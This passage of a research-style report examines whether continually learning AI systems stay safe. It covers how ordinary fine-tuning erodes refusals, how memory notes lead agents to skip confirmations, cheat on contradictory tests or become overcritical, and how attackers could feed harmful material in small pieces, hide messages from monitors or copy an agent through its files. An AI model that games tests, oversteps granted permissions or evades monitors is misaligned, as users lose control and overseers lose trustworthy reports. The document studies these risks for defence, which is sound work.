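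The loss is greatest for safeguards that depend on the model's ignorance. Developers can filter dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons, out of a model's initial training data. A frozen model may still find that material on the internet, but it can absorb only so much in one conversation. A continual learner could study it for months and combine what it learned. It could also learn how the developer's latest safeguards work, if that information is public. The sequence cites research by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtering was the strongest available defence against people who retrain a model to make it harmful, but suggests that this defence probably won't carry over to continual learners.

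A filter on what the system learns after release could replace some of this protection. Companies that let customers retrain a model can examine the whole dataset first, but an attacker could teach a continually learning system the same material in pieces over several weeks, and each piece might look harmless. If the system stores what it learns as text, the filter can also examine the stored notes, where the pieces may by then be together, but if the system learns by updating its weights, the filter can examine only the inputs.

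*Perspectives on continual learning* records some disagreement about how much this matters. One respondent thought that filtering already mattered less for the many agents that can search the web, while two others thought it would still shape a model's early concepts and tendencies. All the respondents to one question expected continual learning to give attackers more ways to retrain a model for harmful purposes. One respondent suggested that AI companies haven't introduced it for this reason, since they can't control what users will write. The sequence also predicts that continual learning will weaken some schemes in which one model oversees another, particularly if the overseer can't see the other model's memories.

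### How continual learning could help alignment

A system that learns after release can also learn to behave better. Developers usually respond to a failure by editing the instructions that a model receives at the start of every conversation. With continual learning, they could instead retrain the model on the situation that went wrong, which might be a more robust fix. They could also repeat character training, which teaches a model consistent values and manners, throughout its life. The sequence describes a model that gets a little of this training every day before it resumes work, and expresses cautious optimism that better character training will make a model's values harder to override.

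By the earlier formula for deviation, if each day's work adds one unit of drift and character training removes a tenth of the total, drift levels off at ten units. If the training becomes less effective over time and removes only a fiftieth, drift levels off at fifty. This could happen because, as Knoche argues, training a model to be honest works only if its concept of honesty still resembles ours.

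The authors also doubt that a system which learns its work efficiently will learn good values equally efficiently. One reason is that nearly every task provides feedback on the work, while values are corrected only when somebody notices a failure. Failures that a model hides therefore go uncorrected. Quick correction helps most with honest mistakes, which may be most of what users encounter, and least with deception.

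Readable memories help more directly, because a monitor could read everything an agent has chosen to remember as well as its reasoning on the current task. A commenter on the same post suggests that an agent's memories may be harder to fake than its statements, and so a better guide to its values. That is plausible as long as the agent isn't choosing its memories with the monitor in mind. Detailed memories would also let an honest agent explain its past actions more accurately than today's models can, because some of them lose their earlier reasoning after answering.

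A survey respondent expected there to be too much legible text for people to review, so even an obvious message between two instances could pass unnoticed. Redwood Research adds that a model may be able to hide a misaligned message in text that looks ordinary. Text is also easy to copy. An agent whose whole personality is stored in a few files could reproduce itself by starting a new agent with those files, without stealing any weights. The sequence describes this as one way in which learning through text may be more dangerous, although it still favors learning through text overall.

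Resetting the system can deal with some of these problems, so the bound matters as well as the legibility. In the example of the self-preserving notes, clearing the store every 30 days and restoring the original would keep them below about one in 570, even if nobody found one. Resets also work on unreadable memories. Mallen also suggests keeping several independent stores, so that a bad value can't reach every instance, and using a copy of the model with no long-term memory as a monitor. These measures also remove useful knowledge, and a reset fails if the agent has saved a copy of the notes elsewhere.

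### Whether a restriction would hold

A company that restricts its own agents may lose customers to one that doesn't. The sequence calls it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will release unbounded, opaque learners to the public, especially if readable ones can do most office work. But it predicts that developers of openly available models will release unbounded learners once continual learning is widespread. If those were much more capable, commercial developers would face pressure to follow. So whether a voluntary restriction lasts depends largely on how much capability developers give up by following it.

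Several commentators collected in the survey post expect the loss to be small. Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that written skills and context would be good enough, and noted that a company that trained new knowledge into the weights would have to start again with every new model or stay one model behind. Dean Ball described a coding agent that searched his earlier projects, found a problem with a dataset he had used two months before, and planned around it. He saw this as a form of learning on the job without any change to the weights.

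Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks language models can't do the hardest kind of research. His example is the development of human knowledge over the past 30,000 years, in which people invented new fields and then built others on top of them. If language models can do such work, he thinks they would need to keep updating their weights to do it. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines developers training a model on text that contains no linear algebra, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The model processes its context through a fixed number of layers before it produces each word, and Byrnes thinks that is too few steps to build up such a chain of new concepts. He argues that writing notes wouldn't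 help, since the model would have to make sense of the notes in the same number of steps. A human student can learn the subject because months of study change the student's brain.

A commenter replies that the model could learn to write explanations suited to how it processes text, so that it could grasp a hard idea in fewer steps the next time. The commenter also thinks that automating AI research may not require such deep new concepts, because many easier improvements remain and models already know the relevant fields. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. If Byrnes is right about weight updates, a restriction would have little effect on office work but would greatly hinder laboratories working on cancer or mathematics, and there would be strong reasons to exempt them.

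The sequence describes one form this exception could take. A company might keep its unbounded learner for internal use and let a few trusted partners use it on difficult research problems. The public would get frozen snapshots, each thoroughly tested before release. This amounts to approving each version before public use, and it keeps most attackers away from the system that is still learning. Inside the company, however, the agent that is hardest to verify would be working on the most demanding problems, possibly including the design of its successors.

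## Does ordinary training data erode safety when weights keep changing?

How much checking a system needs depends partly on how ordinary training affects it. If training on harmless data preserves safe behaviour, the inductive step holds by default for most updates, and a developer needs only light checks for attacks and accidents. If harmless data erodes safety, every update is a risk and needs either a thorough check or a countermeasure during training. Most experiments on this question measure refusals, usually by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

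### Harmless data and refusals

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on widely used datasets of ordinary instructions weakens a model's refusals, even when the data contains nothing malicious. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) recounts that they trained the open model Llama-2-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for fewer than 100 steps, and that refusals dropped sharply within the first five.

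Training on some harmless examples erodes safety much more than training on others. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Luxi He and colleagues sorted examples by their gradients, which show how training on each example would change the weights. Training a model on 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Ordinary filters for toxic text struggle to detect such examples.

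Finding and removing the damaging examples may only partly help. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers picked the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with the model's safety training. Fine-tuning on these still gave an attack success rate above 52% for every version of the model they tried. This is much higher than the 13% for random examples in the earlier experiment, probably because the models, training settings and tests differed.

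The amount of data matters too. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) started from a model trained on 1,000 refusals and 9,000 harmless instructions, then trained it further on between 1,000 and 10,000 harmless examples. As the number of examples grew, harmful answers hardly increased at first, then rose quickly, then levelled off. The experiment didn't test whether the same happens when data arrives in small pieces. If it does, a product that learned from 200 new examples a night would show little change over the first few nights, and a developer who relaxed the checks for that reason would do so just before harmful answers started rising quickly.

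*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that as a model trained repeatedly on the same data, its accuracy on the task and the success rate of attacks on it both kept rising. The loss of safety was extreme for harmful data, where Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing almost everything to answering almost everything within 20 passes, and milder for mathematics and code. Four existing defences delayed this loss considerably, but none stopped it.

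### Why refusals wear away

One explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one because both depend on the same weights. Another is that safety training is small compared with the training that comes before it. A model learns language from an enormous amount of text, most of which contains no refusals, and then learns to refuse from a comparatively tiny dataset, so further training of any kind may return it to its earlier behavior. Jiaming Ji and colleagues call this elasticity, and found that models with more safety training behave better at first but revert faster. If that holds generally, a developer can't solve the problem just by doing more safety training before release.

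A third account concerns the geometry of the weights. ShengYun Peng and colleagues changed the weights of several open models in random directions and found a "safety basin", a region in which the model keeps refusing harmful requests, with a sharp edge beyond which it stops. Scrivens's certified balls depend on a region of this kind, and the basin is some evidence that one exists. But these measurements have the same weakness as Scrivens's, because training doesn't move the weights in random directions. The same researchers found that fine-tuning on harmful data moves a model out of the basin. A sharp edge would also make monitoring difficult, because a model near the edge refuses as reliably as one in the middle.

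### Protecting refusals during an update

If refusals are a skill that the model forgets, methods for preventing forgetting should help. Alssum, Itani and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B in *Unforgotten Safety* (2025). They first trained the model on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. Then they fine-tuned it on one of three tasks: school mathematics, judging whether a film review is positive, or writing Python code. The table gives the attack success rate after this fine-tuning, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

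| Method | How it works | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| DER (replay) | Also trains on stored harmful requests, keeping the outputs close to the safe model's | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| A-GEM (projection) | Removes the part of each update that would worsen answers to the stored requests | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| LwF (regularization) | Keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
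| EWC (regularization) | Penalises changes to the weights that matter most for refusals | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| MagMax (merging) | After training, keeps for each weight whichever recorded change was largest | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |

Plain fine-tuning did ten times as much damage with mathematics as with film reviews, so a developer can't assume that one harmless dataset is much like another. Replay almost eliminated the damage. For each stored request $x$, DER keeps the safe model's raw output scores $z$, and it trains on

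$$\text{loss on the new task} + \lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2,$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's output and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull back towards the safe model. It needed few stored requests, 250 for the mathematics task, and the model's score on the mathematics test fell only from 24.8% to 22.0%.

The researchers then replaced a tenth of the task data with harmful examples. Plain fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to between 77% and 87%, while DER kept it below 6% and A-GEM allowed up to 16.6%. LwF kept the rate low at first, but it rose to 55.6% on the mathematics task once a fifth of the data was harmful. DER also made the model refuse more harmless requests. With a tenth of the data harmful, the model trained on mathematics with DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning. Over hundreds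 of updates, a developer would have to watch for a model that refuses more and more.

*Unforgotten Safety* covers only two stages, safety training and one task. The results show that replay can protect refusals through a single update. Replaying the same 250 stored requests might stop working after the model had trained on them hundreds of times, since it might memorise them and forget how to handle other requests.

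### Several tasks in a row

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained three open models on four harmless tasks in succession: general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. Their method for limiting safety loss needs no stored safety data. For each batch, it discards examples on which the model does unusually well or badly, measures how much each remaining example would change the weights, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose changes are closest to the median size.

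The discarded examples looked harmless, and a person checking the data for danger would have approved all of them. On one dataset of 10,000 instructions, the examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group, and many were classification tasks or short factual questions. The models had learned to give long answers, so training on one-word answers produced large gradients.

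| Model | Plain training | Random selection of examples | Selection by gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

These attack success rates are averages over the checkpoints saved after each task, not the rates after the last task. They varied widely between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points for Llama under plain training. Selection by gradient size clearly lowered the average rates, and by more than random selection did, with little loss of accuracy on the tasks. But before this training, Qwen2.5 and Llama answered only about 2% and 3% of the same harmful requests. Even with the best protection, Llama's average rate was nearly six times its starting rate, so a gate that compared each version with the original would have rejected it.

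Bach and colleagues also tried EWC, which penalises changes to important weights. It roughly halved the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 but made little difference on Llama, where the rate was 40.2%. On a broader set of attacks, the success rate was slightly higher with EWC (31.0%) than with no protection (27.8%), while selection by gradient size cut it to 5.0%. Capping the size of each update barely helped either, which suggests that particular examples cause the problem, not just large steps.

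There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The researchers put general instructions first to reduce the models' excessive refusals, so that step may account for part of the rise in harmful answers. Their explanation, that short answers do the most damage, also doesn't fit well with the film reviews in *Unforgotten Safety*, where one-word answers did the least. Perhaps a one-word answer has a large effect for its length but gives the model little text to learn from. Nobody can yet reliably predict how much a harmless dataset will weaken a model's safety.

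### Updates that avoid protected directions

Researchers can also restrict the direction in which each update moves the weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, developed a method of this kind, though they used it for the reverse problem of keeping a model's general abilities intact during safety training. They took small sets of ordinary examples, calculated the gradients that would affect the model's performance on them, and removed those directions from each safety update $g$:

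$$\tilde g = g - U(U^\top g).$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the protected directions. On Llama-3.1-8B, two rounds of ordinary safety training cut the score on an instruction-following test from 67.3 to 43.3. With the projection, that score fell only to 57.7. The model scored 94.5 out of 100 on a test of refusing harmful requests with the projection and 99.9 without it.

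A developer could swap the roles and protect the directions that affect refusals while the model learns from its users. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* proposes a constraint with this aim, and A-GEM is a milder version, since it intervenes only when an update would make refusals worse. The difficulty in a long sequence is that the guarantee is local. For a small step $\Delta$, the loss on the protected examples changes by about

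$$g_{\text{ref}}\cdot\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta,$$

where $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient of that loss and $H$ describes how it curves. The projection makes the first term zero but leaves the second. If the second term adds 0.001 to the loss at each update, it adds about 1 over 1,000 updates. Nor does the projection repair anything, because it blocks movement along the protected directions whether that movement would help or harm. In terms of the earlier formula for deviation, projection makes each error $e$ smaller, while replay also supplies a correction $c$ that stops the errors from adding up.

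The protected directions also move as the model changes. In one set of experiments, the model's score on a hard factual test fell from 3.3% to 1.6% during ordinary safety training with no protection. Recalculating the directions every five steps kept the score at 3.4%, but calculating them only once, at the start, left it at 1.5%. The developer of a system that learns indefinitely would have to keep recalculating the directions from examples that still represent what needs protecting.

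### Keeping six sets of preferences

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined replay, regularization and projection. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on six datasets in a row, covering helpfulness, harmlessness, truthfulness and following instructions. Each dataset contains pairs of answers with a label for the one people preferred.

The method replays a sample of the earlier pairs, but gives less weight to those the model already handles well. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the preferred answer being better, the pair's weight is $(1-p)^2$. A pair the model ranks correctly with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01, one it rates at 50% has a weight of 0.25, and one it ranks incorrectly with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.81. After training on each dataset, the method removes the minor parts of the change to the model's weights and halves the part that overlaps with the changes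 from earlier datasets.

After the sixth dataset, this method averaged 37.7 across all six, compared with 22.3 for plain sequential training and 38.0 for a model trained on all six at once. Plain training lost about 13 points on average on the earlier datasets, while this method gained about one. It also did well with the datasets in reverse order and on two other open models.

This is the most encouraging result for a long series of updates, since it covers the most stages and reports what the model retained at the end. But two-thirds of the score comes from how closely the wording matches a reference answer and the rest from another language model's grades, so it doesn't test refusals. All six datasets also teach some form of good conduct. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn new values without losing old ones, but not what happens when the new data is unrelated to values,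 as is most of what a coding assistant or an office tool would learn from.

### When narrow data has broad effects

Refusals can weaken without any other change in the model's character. More seriously, training on one subject might change how a model behaves on every subject. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported the emergent misalignment described earlier. They fine-tuned a model only to write insecure code, and it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity.

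In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. Harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests, and it changed them far more than correct advice did. This somewhat supports light checks, because accurate data on a narrow subject had comparatively little effect on the models' general character. But subtly bad advice is hard to recognise, and a real product's logs will contain some of it.

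In the same study, the change was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, so a single overall score would have hidden it. Small changes are also hard to tell from noise. If a model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9%, and each figure came from 1,000 answers, the developer would be comparing four cases with nine, a difference that chance alone would produce fairly often. The developer would need about 4,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

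OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of the same kind in a commercial product. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to a reward it had used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

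OpenAI had applied the reward only when the personality was switched on, but the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality as in answers with it. Some of the model's own answers went into later training data, which reinforced the habit. The company withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and its testers noticed goblins immediately. OpenAI had to tell the model in its instructions to avoid them.

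The goblin habit did no harm, and it came from a developer's own reward, not from user data. Still, it is good evidence that behavior trained in one setting can spread to others in a leading commercial model. People noticed it because "goblin" is a conspicuous word, not because a test score fell, and finding the cause took several model releases. A slight increase in flattery or in willingness to hide mistakes could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice.

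### From a few updates to hundreds

Together, the experiments suggest that training on harmless data can erode a model's safety if developers take no precautions. They are much weaker evidence about how fast safety would decline in a product that keeps learning, or whether it would decline at all with reasonable precautions.

The longest of these sequences has six stages, while Cursor makes about 1,750 checkpoints a year. The stages are also much larger than a typical product update might be, with thousands of examples from one source, sometimes repeated several times. Small updates with mixed data could each do less damage, or they could add up to the same damage more gradually. The evidence on the amount of data doesn't settle this, because the damage levelled off in one experiment and kept growing in another.

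Most of the models had between 2 billion and 8 billion weights, and in *Unforgotten Safety* the researchers did the safety training themselves with a single dataset. Commercial models get much more safety training, and their developers can repeat it as often as they like. That might make their safety behavior last longer, unless elasticity makes them revert faster. The ordinary training data came from public collections that researchers chose, and the models mostly learned by imitating written answers. Cursor instead rewards its model according to how users respond, which may affect safety quite differently.

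The largest gap in the evidence is that refusal rates show little about a model's goals. A model with almost any goal could have a 99% refusal rate, and a model that has become worse at refusing may only have forgotten a rule. Replay makes refusal rates harder to interpret, because a model that is still being trained on refusals will keep refusing, and its refusals become less informative about what else the updates have changed.

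### An experiment on real use

A company that already retrains its model on users' behaviour could answer much of the question. It would take a log of real use, with users' consent, and divide it into several hundred updates in the order the data arrived. It would keep one copy of a released checkpoint frozen and train three others on the log, one plainly, one with replay, and one with both replay and selection of examples. At Cursor's pace, 300 updates would cover about two months of use. The company should repeat each training run several times, because in the work of Bach and colleagues one run lost far more mathematical skill than otherwise identical runs.

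After every update, the company would give each copy the same 4,000 test questions. Each copy would produce 1.2 million answers over the whole run, which a computer could grade. The questions should cover harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a range of character traits, with each trait scored separately. The company should leave some kinds of harm out of the replayed examples to test whether replay preserves a general habit of refusing. If a copy kept refusing only the kinds of harm that were replayed, replay would have preserved only a memory of those cases.

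*RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure of change between one version and the next:

$$D_{t,t+1} = P\big(g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)\big),$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the kind of outcome that version $t$ gives for request $x$, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. The measure identifies which requests to inspect, but it can't detect a worse answer where the outcome is still "answer", so the company would also have to grade the content.

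Comparison with the frozen copy is essential because the effects of successive updates can cancel or add up. If each of 300 updates changed the outcome for 0.5% of requests, the last version might agree with the first on every request or on none. Comparing against the frozen copy would also reveal a slow decline that comparison with the previous version misses. With 4,000 questions and a refusal rate near 95%, a fall of two percentage points over the whole run would be clearly detectable.

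If the plainly trained copy stayed as safe as the frozen one, the company would have good grounds for light checks on updates of that kind. If only the protected copies stayed as safe, it would need to protect every update. If they became less safe too, it would need to test each update thoroughly or update less often. Because the log records how people responded to an earlier model, it couldn't show how users would have reacted to the changed copies, or what those copies would then have learned from them.

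## Does learning through memory and context erode safety, and is it easier to check?

Replay can protect refusals when the weights change, but most products that learn after release keep the weights fixed and use a memory store.

Some researchers think learning through memory and context makes verification easier. If the weights never change, the checkpoint that evaluators approved is still the one in use, and everything it has learned since is in a file. A developer can read the file, filter it, delete a bad entry or restore last week's copy. The LessWrong sequence on continual learning favours text for roughly these reasons. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to text as discrete and reversible, whereas nobody can precisely roll back changes to weights.

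Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Remembering More, Risking More* that an agent's safety depends on what has accumulated in its memory, so evaluators have to measure it over time. On that view, an agent whose memory has changed has to be verified as a new system, even if its weights are the same.

### Why the same weights can behave like different ones

A verifier has to track the whole state of an agent, including its memory, because stored text can have exactly the same effect as a change to the weights. In each layer of a transformer, an attention step combines information from all the preceding text into a vector, and a weight matrix $W$ then multiplies that vector. Let the vector be $a$ when the model sees only the question and $a_C$ when it also sees the memory, and define

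$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

Since $a^\top a = \lVert a\rVert^2$, we have $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C$. A model without the memory, but with its matrix changed by $\Delta W$, would compute the same result at this step. Similar changes in the other layers, plus a constant where a signal bypasses the matrix, would reproduce the whole computation for that word.

$\Delta W$ depends on $a$, so it differs for every word of every answer. A memory therefore acts like a separate small weight update for each situation, rather than one new set of weights, and these updates disappear when the text is removed. The Bayesian model of Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues is consistent with this, since it predicted the effects of both added context and steering.

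So "the same checkpoint" means the same stored weights, but not the same behaviour. An agent that looks up entries as it needs them may also behave differently from one question to the next, even if it learns nothing in between. If it has 1,000 notes and reads three at a time, it could read any of about 166 million sets. Developers can test only a tiny fraction of these, so they have to assume that notes that are harmless individually are also harmless together.

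### Refusals after an agent has gained experience

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked on ordinary software bugs for three rounds and summarised its strategies as text. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without those summaries in its context. Without the summaries, it refused 99.4% of the requests and 0.6% of the attacks succeeded. With them, it refused 54.4% and 20.6% succeeded, while the remaining 25% were neither refused nor successful.

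In another experiment, the researchers wrote short histories for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each showing a shortcut that had earned good ratings. Without memory, none of the seven models did anything unsafe. With the histories, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases. One medical agent, whose earlier patients had liked being reassured, suggested deep breathing to a person who had been shot. Because the researchers chose histories that favored the shortcut, the experiment shows that memory can have this effect but gives little evidence of how often it does in practice.

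They also ran a customer-service agent for 100 rounds with simulated users and gave it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. A developer who tested the agent at round 50 would have approved it, and extrapolating from the earlier tests would not have predicted the change. This was a single run with ten questions per test, so it doesn't show how common such drops in safety are.

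*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose memories came only from harmless tasks, such as using websites or moving objects around a simulated house. The agents wrote down lessons from each task and looked up the three most relevant ones for the next. The researchers tested them on separate, harmful tasks, and in the household setting they repeated the test every 20 steps. The attack success rate rose early for all seven models, then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting rate. It may have levelled off because the agents read only three lessons at a time, however many they had stored. Agents that read seven or nine lessons behaved worse than those that read one or three.

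A longer input can change a model's answers regardless of what the input contains. To test for this, the researchers removed the memories and lengthened the agent's instructions by the same amount. The table gives the attack success rate for web-browsing agents on 100 harmful tasks.

| Model | Before learning | With memories of harmless tasks | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
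| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The rise for Claude is only five tasks and could be chance, but all five models also got worse in the household test. This is good evidence that the content of the memories matters, not only their length. However, GPT-4o wrote the longer instructions and added clarifications and constraints, so they weren't neutral filler and may have made the agents more careful. In the household test, Claude was safer with the longer instructions (26.8%) than at the start (30.1%).

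Most answers that turned from safe to unsafe did so because a memory encouraged the agent to carry out a procedure. But in the household test, 18% to 39% of them, depending on the model, changed because the memory helped the agent format its answer correctly. Those agents had probably failed at the harmful task for a technical reason, so the rates before learning made them look safer than they were.

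Zhao and colleagues also ran one agent, based on Qwen3-32B, for more than 800 steps. The success rate of attacks on it rose from about 52% to over 55% and stayed up. They describe this as a continuing decline in safety, but the test had only 657 cases, so chance could produce a rise of about three points between two separate measurements. The run is better evidence that safety doesn't recover by itself than that it keeps getting worse.

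When a GPT-4o agent also met harmful tasks and stored its refusals in memory, its attack success rate rose much less, but it completed fewer harmless tasks. Replay has a similar drawback when weights change.

### Comparing an agent with its frozen twin

Before-and-after tests can't show whether an agent would have failed anyway, because the same agent may act differently on the same task from one run to the next. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each learning agent with a copy that could not update itself. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. They first did ordinary tasks that involved no attacks but put pressure on them to be quicker or more thorough. During these tasks, the learning agents could change their instructions, their way of handling memory, or their tools. The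 researchers then switched learning off and gave both versions tests in which a habit from the earlier tasks might do harm.

In tests by Das and colleagues, learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and frozen versions of the same agents failed none. Much of that contrast comes from how the tests were chosen. The researchers kept only tests that the frozen agents passed, then rewrote each one up to five times in search of a version that the learning agent failed. The results for all the versions they tried are more informative. The learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the frozen ones 833 (24%). On 242 of these versions only the frozen agent failed, so learning may sometimes have prevented a failure. Even the eight-point gap probably overstates the effect in ordinary use, since the search favoured tasks that would expose the learning agents. On the selected tests, learning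 also raised the share of tasks that agents completed from 35.7% to 47.2%, so a developer who forbade it would lose a real benefit.

Agents that could change how they handled memory failed 37% of the tests, compared with 39% for those that could change their instructions and 56% for those that could change their tools. One agent built a tool that hid private details only if the user asked it to.

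Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a different control. They saved copies of an office assistant's memory after every 200 interactions and put the same 40 questions to each copy, without letting the assistant store anything from the test. They also ran each question with no memory, and counted a failure only if the memory-free answer was safe and they could trace the harmful content to the memory. Fixed questions matter because the material an assistant handles can also change over time. When they ran an agent on the mailbox of an employee of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, failures accumulated both with and without memory because the emails became more sensitive. A company that plotted incidents over the life of a product could mistakenly blame memory for such an increase.

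On a fixed set of questions, the failure rate usually rose as the memory grew. In two simulated workplaces, a medical practice and a university office, it reached 30% to 50% for several memory designs that search the whole history, but stayed at about 10% to 20% for one that keeps only recent material. Shuffling the interactions didn't remove the rise, so the increase came mainly from how much the memory contained. The researchers had picked questions that at least one design had failed, so ordinary users would see much lower rates, but the rate also rose on random questions.

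### Whether harmless entries stay harmless together

The simplest way to check a memory store is to filter what goes into it. This is hard even when an attacker is involved. Lin and colleagues tested 40 attacks on the learning process of Hermes, an open-source agent, and its security scanner blocked only one. Without an attacker, there may be no malicious content for a filter to detect.

In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' examples, an assistant received two emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other offering a colleague £25,000. In its memory, it summarised these as severance payments of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. Both emails were authorised and the summary was nearly true, but nobody had authorised the promise. Memory designs that often retrieved summaries tended to fail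 more than designs that retrieved the original text.

The other notes an agent has stored can also change a note's effect. The same researchers tested agents that work on a developer's own computer and keep notes in plain text files. Each agent had a note describing a routine job that would expose passwords if the agent followed it without thinking. The researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of ordinary, unrelated notes, and in all seven combinations of model and software, the agents exposed passwords more often as the notes accumulated. Each test had only 20 jobs and the failure counts were small, with GPT-5.4 reaching two on one platform and six on the other. Still, a person who approved the dangerous note because the agent handled it safely when it had few other notes would have been wrong about its behavior after more were added.

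A developer can instead check the combination when the agent retrieves it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a question with those in the retrieved entries and predicts whether the answer will be unsafe. It caught 97% of failures in the medical practice and 98% in the university office. But its $F_1$ scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of warnings that are correct, were only 0.692 and 0.573. These scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false in the first setting and 60% in the second. On ordinary questions, where failures are rarer, the share of false warnings would be higher. A developer could still use the monitor by having the agent answer flagged questions without memory, but users would then often lose memory that was harmless.

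### What a reader of the store can predict

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, November 2026 preprint) gives the best evidence on whether reading the memory store is enough. In the study, users asked an agent to stop requesting confirmation during small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the agent wrote a note about this. In a new session with the note in its context, the agent faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as a large payment to an unverified account. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%.

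A person who read those notes would have seen a problem. The researchers used a five-level scale of how much a permission covers to compare 599 notes with what the user had said, and 93% of the notes were broader. One recorded that the user did not want to be asked before actions such as deletions. A developer could reject notes like that, or have the agent rewrite them with the user's original limits.

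But the ratings didn't consistently predict how often the agents acted unsafely, so approving only the narrower notes would not reliably make the agents safer. In another test, agents read the raw transcript of the earlier session, which can't be broader than what the user said. Unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60% for the same two models. The agents had drawn a general rule from a specific event while reading the transcript, and that rule did not appear in the memory store.

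The effect of memory also depends on the model. In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests, a task where changing the tests was correct, and kept notes on how they did it. They then worked on a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. With notes from ten repair sessions, Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of cases, up from 29%. Fable 5, a stronger model, went from 18% to 19%. Each model wrote its own notes, so the difference may be partly due to what the notes said. If it is due to how each model responds to notes, a memory store would need to be approved again whenever the developer replaced the model, even if the store had not changed.

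Harmful memories don't always make an agent more permissive. After users complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, Opus 4.7 wrote notes that led it to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without memory. A filter for signs of recklessness would have let through a note to be rigorous.

Most of the models in these experiments came from Anthropic, which also employs one of the researchers. The researchers designed the high-stakes tasks to reveal harm and always loaded the note, which a real agent might not retrieve. But these limits don't easily explain the result of the comparison with transcripts, and that result means reading a memory store can't replace testing the agent that uses it.

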